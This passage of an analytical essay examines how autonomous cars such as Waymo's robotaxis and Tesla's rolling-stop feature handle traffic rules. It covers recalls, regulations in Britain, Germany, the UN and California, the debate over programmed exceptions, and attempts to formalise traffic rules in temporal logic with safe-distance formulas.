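The filing does not support such a verdict for 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane. Waymo gives both causes, again with "and/or", and does not name the other hazards. Suppose a lorry brakes hard in front of the car and the only free space is behind the cones. Moving there avoids a collision with the lorry but could put the car among road workers. If something like that happened, two instructions conflicted, and the traffic code may not have settled which should take priority. If the cars misidentified the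 closed lane as open, there was no conflict. The cause may have differed among the seven cars.

Waymo addressed both possible causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards. The new software also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, without waiting for certainty, which helps whichever cause was responsible. Waymo had restricted freeway driving in May and began to resume it on 25 June.

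Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to get past a highway patrol car, and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV did not need to know whether perception or priorities were at fault, because the cars kept entering places where people were working. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in the rest of the country the following week.

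On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, though another report repeats the 3,871 from the June filing. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo said that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. There were no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month the company still had no remedy except to keep its cars off freeways, and the cause of the eleven autumn incidents remains unknown. Entering a closed lane and continuing in it may be separate problems. A car already behind the cones has to stop in a work zone, drive on through it or cross back into fast traffic, and the rule "do not enter" doesn't cover that choice.

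Waymo's flood recall is similarly hard to classify. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove into floodwater on a road in San Antonio, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect: on faster roads, a car may slow but not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. The system might have underestimated the water, or it might have weighed the flood against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, and the description fits both explanations.

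By contrast, Waymo's earlier recall of more than 1,200 cars followed low-speed collisions with gates and chains, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars after collisions, says fix already in place*. No reasonable reading of a traffic code lets a car drive into a gate, so the fault lay in the machine rather than in the wording of the rules.

### When a police officer directs traffic

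A police officer's signals override traffic lights and signs, but this order of priority does not resolve two problems involving the police that Waymo had in the autumn of 2026.

On about 10 November, a Waymo car in California came up behind a rolling roadblock, also called a traffic break. Hogan explains the manoeuvre in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. One or more highway patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens up a stretch of empty road ahead, giving crews time to clear debris or an accident. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove on to the shoulder before police blocked its way.

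When Hogan first encountered a traffic break, after moving to California, he didn't know what it was. He slowed down anyway, because a police car swerving with its lights on probably didn't mean he should speed up. He argues that driving is as much a social activity as a matter of rules, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for driverless cars. He says the traffic break exposed a gap in the written rules, since no sign or signal tells drivers to stay behind the patrol car.

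That is plausible, but a simpler possible explanation is that the system misclassified the patrol car as a slow vehicle drifting between lanes. A car following the ordinary rules would not normally overtake on the shoulder either, so even a system that could not recognise a traffic break should have had a reason to hold back. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this improvement applies only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and police can start a rolling roadblock on an open freeway. Without the car's record of what it detected and predicted, the event cannot be classified.

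The second recall of 19 November concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

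A police officer's signal overrides a traffic light, but it is less clear how long the signal lasts once the officer is out of sight. If an officer holds up a hand to stop a car at a green light, and a bus then passes between them, the rule can be read in two ways. The car may have to wait until the officer waves it on, or the signal may count only while the officer is visibly directing traffic, in which case the green light applies again as soon as the bus blocks the view. Nearly every human driver would wait, because they know the officer is still standing behind the bus.

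Even perfect sensing does not fully settle this, because a bus can block a camera's view of the officer. If Waymo's software stopped tracking the officer, who was still there, as soon as the view was blocked, the fault is best counted as a perception failure. If it kept tracking the officer but treated the signal as expired, it filled a gap in the rule with the wrong answer. Waymo's description of the recall, as reported in Claims Journal, is compatible with both explanations.

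Hogan raises similar cases in which the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer, or an officer may divert traffic on to a highway where a driverless car is not allowed to go. Since the California ban, the highway case has been a real conflict between two authorities. The officer's signal overrides the signs at the junction, but human drivers have never needed to know whether it also overrides an order from the DMV. Hogan expects Waymo to deal with such situations as they come up, "recall by recall". The closed lanes show that a company can know about a problem, issue a remedy and still be working on it five months later.

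### How the events compare with Waymo's crash record

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Rivers cites a Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. When it announced the school bus recall, Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

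Hardly any of the events above would change these numbers. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect or from the closed lanes in the autumn. The hand-signal recall followed a collision. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, but too little is known to say whether a gap in any rule contributed.

The crash record gives good reason to doubt that the recalls show Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Human drivers break the same rules. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing does not give the rate.

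Still, the number of injury crashes is a poor measure of whether a car obeys the law. In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. No legislator would accept that, but it doesn't appear in the crash statistics. Software mistakes also repeat in a way that human mistakes don't. Five cars drove past the closure signs in Phoenix on one day, and seven entered the coned lane in the Bay Area on another. If a company installs a wrong ranking across its fleet, every car can commit the same violation in the same situation until somebody notices.

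Twelve citations in about seven weeks, at two million miles a week, is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. This rate doesn't measure how often the cars commit a violation when they encounter a stopped school bus, because on most of those miles there was no school bus in sight. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered one. Dividing the violations by the total number of encounters would give a rate that could be fairly compared with that of human drivers.

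## May an autonomous car break a traffic rule when a good driver would?

Waymo did not intend its cars to pass stopped school buses, but a manufacturer can also program a car to break a traffic rule deliberately, because good drivers sometimes do. Whether the law allows this depends partly on how legislators wrote the duty. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not exceed 50 km/h", from standards, such as "drive with due care". A rule fixes in advance what counts as a violation, while a standard describes a quality the driving must have and leaves a court to decide afterwards whether it had that quality.

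### Why traffic law uses both

Germany's road traffic regulations put a rule and a standard in the same section. The standard requires drivers to go slowly enough to keep control of the vehicle, given the road, traffic, visibility and weather. The rule limits them to 50 km/h in built-up areas, even in the best conditions. Someone who drives at 45 km/h through thick fog in a built-up area obeys the rule but probably violates the standard.

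From December 1995, the American state of Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on its open highways and required only that they be driven at a reasonable speed. A driver ticketed for doing 85 mph appealed, and in 1998 the state's supreme court struck the law down as too vague because an ordinary motorist could not know which speed would break it. Legislators brought back a numerical limit the next year.

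A rule can also fail by requiring a precaution that doesn't help. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who cannot tell whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In 1934 it heard the case of Pokora, a truck driver who could not see the main track because parked rail cars blocked his view. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out would have been useless, since a train could arrive while Pokora was walking back to his truck. The court abandoned the rule and returned to asking whether the driver had been reasonably careful.

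Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains the choice between them by cost. A rule is more expensive to write, because legislators have to work out the answer beforehand. A standard is more expensive to apply, because somebody has to work out the answer in each case. If writing the rule costs an extra D, and the rule saves s each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper when

n × s > D

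where n is the number of times it applies. Speeding is common enough to justify a number, while the duty of care covers situations too rare or too varied to list.

This reasoning changes when the driver is a machine, because somebody has to decide what due care means before the trip begins. If legislators set only a standard, such as due care, the manufacturer in effect writes the rule and installs it in every car, although a court or regulator may later reject it.

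### Britain and Germany

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport minister authorise a driverless car only if it can travel "safely and legally". The minister must judge safety using a statement of safety principles, which is written so that authorised cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Travelling "legally" means doing so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

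The car therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but the Act defines infractions strictly. A car commits one if it does anything that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. After a single infraction, the minister may suspend the car's authorisation, fine the company or order it to prevent a repeat. The minister doesn't have to use these powers, and so could overlook a car crossing a solid line to avoid a child.

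The definition of an infraction contains no express exception for such a case. English law excuses some offences that a driver commits to avoid death or serious injury, but the excuse depends partly on what the driver believed. The Act treats the imaginary driver's state of mind as unprovable, so it is unclear how the excuse would work. The "acceptably low risk" test doesn't depend on why a car breaks a rule. A car that crosses a solid line once a month by mistake could have the same risk of an infraction as one that does so once a month to avoid a collision.

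The scheme is not yet running. In June 2026 the relevant part of the Act had not yet come into force, and the minister cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves the safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles that month in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Consultation ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

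The first of the ten draft principles is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, with no stated exception. The third calls for "contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm". The draft does not rank the two, so it leaves open what a car should do when avoiding harm means breaking a rule. Existing law already has exceptions that resolve some apparent conflicts. The Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so a car stuck behind a broken-down van in Britain may lawfully go round it.

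The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that British law already uses "careful and competent" as its benchmark for human driving. People who attended the department's workshops often found the phrase ambiguous, though they could readily describe the behaviour it suggested. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but small early fleets would not produce enough data to test it. Regulators are turning to driving tests instead. British driving examiners have adapted their own assessment framework for driverless cars, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering holding automated lane-keeping systems to the level of skill a person needs to start training as an examiner. A test drive can show whether a car is smooth, alert and considerate, but it may well include no situation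 in which the law and good driving conflict.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless car to be able to comply with the traffic rules by itself. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk condition, which means stopping in the safest place it can. It then proposes manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who can approve one remotely.

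This procedure leaves the decision to a person instead of the software, but the car blocks the road while it waits, and the person may get the answer wrong, as Waymo's remote worker did in Austin. It also does not help when a child runs into the road, because there is no time to ask. For emergencies, the German law separately requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority.

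### The UN regulation and California's notices

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, with support from major car markets including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that their systems comply with traffic rules, according to UN News (2026). The systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

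UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month, while the British transport department expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for the binding regulation, because countries that apply such regulations normally have six months to object. A parallel global technical regulation binds a country only once it is adopted into that country's law.

The UN regulation leaves much of the detail to manufacturers. It relies on a company's safety management, monitoring after launch and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe. It puts less weight on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer that wanted its cars to break a rule in some circumstances would presumably have to defend that choice in its safety case. Basic terms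 were still under discussion a month before adoption. One proposal would have counted animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

According to the law firm Bennett Jones' summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulation does not allow a car to rely on systems that modify themselves through real-time learning, so the car cannot pick up local driving habits as it drives. If it breaks a rule because local drivers do, somebody has put that behaviour in beforehand, through code or training data.

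To get a permit under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must certify that its system is designed to obey the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the car's occupants or other road users. Justia's *California Code of Regulations* contains a similar exception for the human drivers who supervise test cars. Swerving across a solid line to avoid a child would clearly qualify. Crossing it to pass a broken-down van just to keep moving probably would not, unless waiting behind the van was dangerous.

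Until recently, Californian police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because they had to hand the ticket to a human driver (The Washington Times, 2025). Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked the behaviour as dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

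Under the regulation, the notice carries no fine. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV investigates, decides what the company has to fix, and can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company cannot fix it. The officer must record the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate, but not the apparent reason for the car's behaviour. However, the DMV can demand video, sensor data and the steering and braking commands, which it could use to check a company's claim that breaking the rule was necessary for safety.

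The DMV can also restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November over an "imminent hazard". As defined in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, an imminent hazard requires a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating until an investigation is complete.

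### The argument over exceptions

One position is that an autonomous car should always follow the written rules. If a company can decide for itself when breaking a rule is justified, it has a reason to find justifications, because faster trips earn more money. Even a well-meant exception can go wrong, as Waymo's courtesy towards school buses did.

Strict rules are also easier to audit. A regulator can test "never cross a solid line" by searching a car's records for crossings. Testing "cross only when a careful driver would" requires someone to judge every crossing. If the car learned this behaviour in training, there may be no written conditions to check it against. If a rule is bad, legislators can change it, as the British exception for stationary vehicles shows. Companies can ask for such changes openly instead of building their own exceptions into software.

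Others argue, by contrast, that a car that follows the traffic code literally will sometimes be dangerous or obstruct other road users. Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, then engineers at Stanford University, make a version of this argument in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). Their framework distinguishes constraints, which the car must satisfy, from costs, which it weighs against one another. They suggest that many traffic laws fit better as costs, since people expect a driver to cross a solid line to get past an obstruction. If breaking a law carried a high enough cost, the car would do so rarely, but it still could.

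Obeying each traffic rule literally is different from obeying the law. Henry Prakken, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, examined Dutch traffic law in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017) and found exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and a need for common sense. One provision of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or obstruct traffic, so a car could follow every specific rule and still break the law by standing in the way. Dutch criminal law also excuses people who break a rule under force majeure, meaning pressure they could not reasonably be expected to resist.

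In 2026, as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin (DeGeurin, 2026, *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*). California has since decided to penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The Austin incident is only weak evidence against literalism, though, because a car can also get stuck when it fails to understand the scene or loses contact with its remote staff.

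Britain's law commissions raised harder examples in a 2018 consultation, asking whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle through, exceed the speed limit, or edge forward through pedestrians. A car that never edges forward could wait outside a football ground for an hour. But a company that programs a car to edge forward has decided in advance to drive towards people and rely on them to move.

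Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate violations by purpose. The strict position is hard to defend when the car has to break a rule to prevent an injury, and California's rules expressly allow such violations. The argument from abuse is much stronger when the violation only saves time or follows custom. Breaking a rule to clear a blocked road falls in between. Germany's approach, in which the car stops and asks a person, seems reasonable there, provided somebody answers quickly.

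The audit argument is also weaker than it first appears. Driverless cars record far more about their surroundings than human drivers could report, so a regulator can check whether an exception applied if its conditions are written down. Tesla once wrote an exception of this kind.

### Tesla's rolling stops

From October 2020, Tesla let selected customers try a test version of "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance feature that a person in the driver's seat had to supervise. At some junctions where every approach has a stop sign, the software could drive through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping, as many human drivers do.

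Tesla's 2022 recall report to NHTSA (22V-037) lists the conditions. The customer had to have switched the function on, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, then agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied publicly that there had been no safety issues because the car continued only when the view was clear.

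The traffic code has no gap here, because a stop sign requires a stop. Rolling through also saved very little time. A car that brakes from 5.6 mph at a gentle 2 metres per second squared and accelerates again at the same rate loses about 1.25 seconds, plus however long it stands still.

Musk's defence depends on the car having detected everything. Tesla's conditions referred only to pedestrians that the car had detected, so if the system missed a child behind a parked van, the exception applied when it should not have. A full stop gives the cameras and the supervising driver more time to notice the child. An exception that relies on the system's perception removes this protection when the system is wrong about what is in front of it, which is when the rule protects people best.

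A common habit such as rolling through stop signs is not necessarily a good one. The British transport department stresses that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than average driving, and a learner who rolled through stop signs would be unlikely to pass a driving test. A defender of the feature could argue that following human custom makes a car more predictable, because a driver behind may expect the car to roll and hit it when it stops, but that driver has a duty to keep a safe distance.

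The strict position is better in this case because Tesla wrote an exception to a safety rule, and offered it to customers as an option, without any legislator's agreement. The exception could still be audited, since its conditions were explicit enough for NHTSA to examine them one by one.

### Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco

Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totalling $957,008. The figures come from the city's transport agency, as reported in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The weekly averages below are calculated from the article's totals.

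| Period | Tickets | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 4,131 | about 145 |

Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco Bay Area also grew, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. There is no comparable figure for human taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who also stop where they shouldn't, so the totals do not show that Waymo's cars park worse than people do.

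Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* that the largest group of tickets, 2,038, was for stopping in transit zones. Others were for blocking traffic, double parking and stopping in bicycle lanes. Herger thinks the city is largely to blame. A taxi must stop within 12 inches of the kerb and keep clear of bus stops, hydrants, driveways and bicycle lanes, and San Francisco is so full of parked cars that there is often no such space near the passenger. The Washington Times reported that the cars typically stop in a restricted zone when the only alternative is a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination.

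Those two alternatives deserve different treatment. Stopping at a bus stop may be safer than stopping in a lane of fast traffic, and California's exception might cover it. A long walk is usually only an inconvenience, though it may be a serious one for a passenger who can't walk far. The rules on where to stop are clear enough in both cases, and a car that followed them strictly would drive on to the next legal space, leaving the passenger to walk.

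The locations suggest that many of the stops were routine. Waymo's cars collected 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another two blocks away and 288 along one short street in the Financial District. Together these are 15% of the total. A good driver might occasionally stop illegally for a passenger, but a company whose cars have received hundreds of tickets at one address can move the pick-up point.

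Some of the burden falls on other people. Waymo's cars delayed the city's transit service by more than two hours in 2024 by parking illegally and colliding with transit vehicles, and the number of tickets rose sevenfold the following year. Waymo's average fine is about $115. At the 2026 rate, fines come to roughly $2 per car per day across 1,200 cars, which a company can easily treat as a cost of doing business. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from the cars' mistakes. A spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by InsideEVs, that it also contests tickets it believes were issued in error.

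Parking tickets like these could have more serious consequences under Britain's Act, which counts anything that incurs a penalty charge as a traffic infraction. They could be grounds for suspending a company's authorisation as well as for fining it. The Act does not quantify an "acceptably low risk" of infractions, so it is uncertain whether a fleet that collected 145 tickets a week would meet that standard.

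## Can traffic rules be written in formal logic?

Tesla's exception for rolling stops was easy to examine because its conditions were explicit. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to make whole groups of traffic rules equally explicit by translating them into logical formulas that a computer can check against a recording of a drive. Checking real traffic this way gives definite results, but they often depend on numbers that the researchers had to choose themselves.

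### Always, eventually, until

Ordinary logic combines statements that are true or false, such as "the light is red", using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Many traffic rules also specify an order, such as stopping before going. Temporal logic handles order by treating a drive as a sequence of moments and adding a few operators.

| Operator | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|
| always p | p is true now and at every later moment |
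| eventually p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that |
| once p | p is true now or was true at some earlier moment |

With an arrow for "if … then", the rule about red lights might become:

always ( light is red → (car stays behind the line until light is green) )

Even this short formula has a flaw, because "until" requires the light to turn green eventually. If the light is stuck on red, a car that waits behind the line forever still breaks the rule. Logicians have a weaker version of "until" that drops this requirement, but somebody has to notice that it is needed.

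Linear temporal logic, the basic version, can express the order of events but not their duration. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so "always[0, 3 s] p" means that p stays true for the next three seconds. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff use metric temporal logic to translate German junction rules in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. One of these rules requires a driver at a stop sign to stop and give way, and translating the requirement to stop takes four steps.

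1. Restate the duty precisely. Before entering the junction, the car must stand still in front of the stop line for at least three seconds.
2. List the basic statements this needs: there is a stop sign, no traffic light is working, the line is in front of the car, the car is stationary.
3. Tie each statement to something measurable. "Stationary" means a speed of at most 0.1 metres per second. "In front" means that the line is ahead and less than a metre away. The car "passes the line" when the line is in front at one moment and not at the next.
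4. Combine the statements:

always ( (car passes the line and there is a stop sign and no traffic light is working) → once ( always[0, 3 s] (line is in front and car is stationary) ) )

The researchers set the three-second and one-metre parameters. A driver who stops for two seconds at an empty junction breaks the formula, and so does one who stops a metre and a half short of the line and then drives on. The formula is also too lenient in one respect, because "once" reaches back to the start of the recording. A car that stopped properly at the previous junction could therefore drive straight through this one and still satisfy the formula. The tests avoid that problem only because Maierhofer and colleagues assume that each recording contains a single junction.

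Signal temporal logic gives a margin instead of just "true" or "false". For a limit of 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), the margin at each moment is 13.9 minus the car's speed. The overall margin is the smallest of these if the rule must "always" hold, or the largest if it must hold "eventually". If a car's speed is 13.0, then 13.6, then 14.2, the margins are 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3, so the car broke the limit by at most 0.3 metres per second. Manas and colleagues consider this useful for rules such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, where it matters how nearly a driver complied. To calculate that margin, though, someone must first decide how many metres are sufficient.

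### From "sufficient distance" to metres

The German code requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead "suddenly slows down or stops". Suppose a car travelling at speed v_r is behind another travelling at v_f in the same lane. The front car brakes at a constant rate a_f until it stops. The rear car keeps its speed for a reaction time t, then brakes at a constant rate a_r.

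A car that brakes steadily from speed v at rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). The front car therefore travels v_f²/(2a_f) before it stops, while the rear car travels v_r·t and then another v_r²/(2a_r). For the rear car to stop behind the front one, the gap between them at the start must be larger than the difference:

d = v_r·t + v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f)

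Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). If the rear car reacts in 0.3 seconds and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the braking terms cancel and d is 9 metres. If the rear car takes a full second to react and can brake only at 6, while the front car can still brake at 8, d is 30 + 75 − 56.25, or about 49 metres. Making "sufficient" precise therefore means choosing three parameters, and reasonable-looking values give distances that differ by a factor of about five. The rear car's manufacturer can measure its reaction time and, on a given road surface, its braking, but has to guess how hard the unknown car in front can brake.

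In the formula, "suddenly stops" also means that the front car stops by braking. If that car instead hits a stationary lorry, it stops in almost no distance, so the last term disappears and the rear car needs 105 metres.

Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, uses a more cautious version of the formula in its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. RSS allows for the possibility that the rear car is speeding up when the front car brakes. If a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the reaction time, the minimum distance is:

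d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f)

Here a_r is the minimum rate at which the rear car must brake when the gap becomes too small, and a_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. RSS has similar definitions for sideways distance and right of way, and is meant to determine which car is responsible for a dangerous situation.

Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from national law. That is true of the model as a whole, but their own motorway rules, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use a distance formula of the same form. The duty to keep a safe distance comes from German law, but they chose the reaction time and braking rates themselves. The table compares the resulting distances for two cars at 30 metres per second, using an illustrative acceleration for RSS.

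| Assumptions | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Reaction 0.3 s, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| Reaction 0.3 s, rear brakes at 10 and front at 10.5 (Maierhofer and colleagues) | 11 m |
| Reaction 1 s, rear brakes at 6 and front at 8 | 49 m |
| The same, but rear may accelerate at 2 m/s² while reacting (RSS) | 60 m |
| Reaction 1 s, rear brakes at 6 and front stops dead | 105 m |

RSS is attractive partly because it reduces these choices to a few numbers. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates a class of dangerous driving scenarios from an international standard into signal temporal logic and defines danger by the RSS distance, which leaves few other parameters to tune. Esterle and colleagues point out that RSS is limited to checking a car against one other car at a time.

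### A crash before the cars stop

The simpler formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before then. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4. Ignoring reaction time, they need 56.25 and 50 metres to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. If they start 10 metres apart, the rear car should stop 3.75 metres behind the front car according to the formula, but it would actually hit the front car after about 1.4 seconds, while both are still moving.

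In 2016, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, worked out exactly when this can happen. The rear car has to be faster, brake harder and stop sooner than the front car. In that case, the required gap is:

d = (v_r − v_f)² / (2(a_r − a_f))

For the two cars above, this gives 12.5 metres, twice the simpler answer.

The team proved the result with Isabelle, a theorem-proving program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. An existing automatic procedure could not handle a formula with seven variables, so people had to guide the proof. The team also used Isabelle to generate a program that checks recorded traffic. The program's method has been proved to classify a gap as safe exactly when the two cars in the model would not collide. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) later published the proof under the same title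 in the Archive of Formal Proofs.

This is a much stronger guarantee than testing can give, but it covers only the cars in the model, which drive in a straight line and brake at a constant rate. In the 2016 version, they also react instantly. The Isabelle proof shows that the distance follows from these assumptions, but not that they hold on a wet road.

### Two translations of one overtaking rule

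A follow-up in 2017 added a reaction time and took on the German rules for overtaking. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, divide the work into two parts. "Codification" turns a sentence into a logical structure, and "concretisation" gives each term in that structure a measurable meaning. The rule that a driver changing lanes to overtake must not endanger anybody behind is easy to codify:

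always ( beginning to overtake → safe distance to the vehicle behind )

Most of the difficulty lies in giving vague legal terms a precise meaning. Rizaldi and his co-authors, some of them legal scholars, had to define "endanger", and they took it to mean failing to keep a safe distance. They note that the law gives no fixed value for that distance, which depends on the road surface and the speeds of both cars.

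Writing a traffic rule in formal logic still involves choosing how to interpret it. The German rule requires an overtaking driver to return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". Under the 2017 formula, the car must begin to return the moment it has left enough room. The 2020 formula by Esterle and colleagues requires only that the car not return before then. A car that passes a lorry and then stays in the left lane for two kilometres therefore breaks the 2017 formula but satisfies the 2020 one. Esterle and colleagues relaxed the rule deliberately because the duty to keep right has so many exceptions.

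The two teams also define overtaking differently. For Rizaldi and colleagues, a car overtakes when it changes lanes, passes and returns. Esterle and colleagues follow German court rulings in which passing is enough. So a car that is already in the left lane when it passes a lorry has overtaken it only under Esterle and colleagues' definition.

This resembles the disagreement among the programmers at West Point, although the translators here were specialists who had studied the law. Unlike the programmers, both teams published their readings, so a lawyer can see where the readings differ and argue for one of them.

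Esterle and colleagues write every rule in the form "always (premise → conclusion)" and put the exceptions into the premise. For example, drivers may not pass on the right unless they are in an acceleration lane, in a lane that leaves the road, or in dense traffic. The law gives no figure for dense traffic, so the team defined it as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres.

### How often human drivers break the formulas

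Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them filmed by drones over German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Formal rule | Threshold the researchers chose | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | Reaction 0.3 s, braking at 10 and 10.5 m/s² | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limit | None for posted limits | 77.9% |
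| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 2 m/s² | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | Up to 20 km/h faster allowed beside slow traffic | 99.2% |
| Do not impede traffic | Less than 54 km/h below the expected speed | 99.8% |
| All the tested rules together | | 36.6% |

Nearly two thirds of the vehicles broke at least one formal rule within a few seconds, and the share would presumably be higher over a whole journey. The thresholds partly explain these results. Almost every vehicle passed the test for impeding traffic, but a car could pass it while driving at 80 km/h on an empty motorway with no speed limit.

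The result for safe distance is more surprising, because 11 metres is very close at 108 km/h. Many of the violations may come from drivers who approach a slower vehicle before pulling out. For a car travelling at 35 metres per second behind a lorry travelling at 22, the same formula requires about 49 metres. The reaction time of 0.3 seconds is more realistic for a machine than for a person, so the test was, if anything, too lenient for human drivers.

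Esterle and colleagues applied the German rules to recordings of traffic merging in Germany and China, using a reaction time of one second. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in the German recordings and 4% in the Chinese ones. These figures cannot be compared with the 37% of vehicles that failed the motorway test, because a driver who is too close for one second fails that test completely. About one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. When a lane ended, around 1% of the vehicles in Germany and more than 2% in China failed to merge one by one as the German rule requires.

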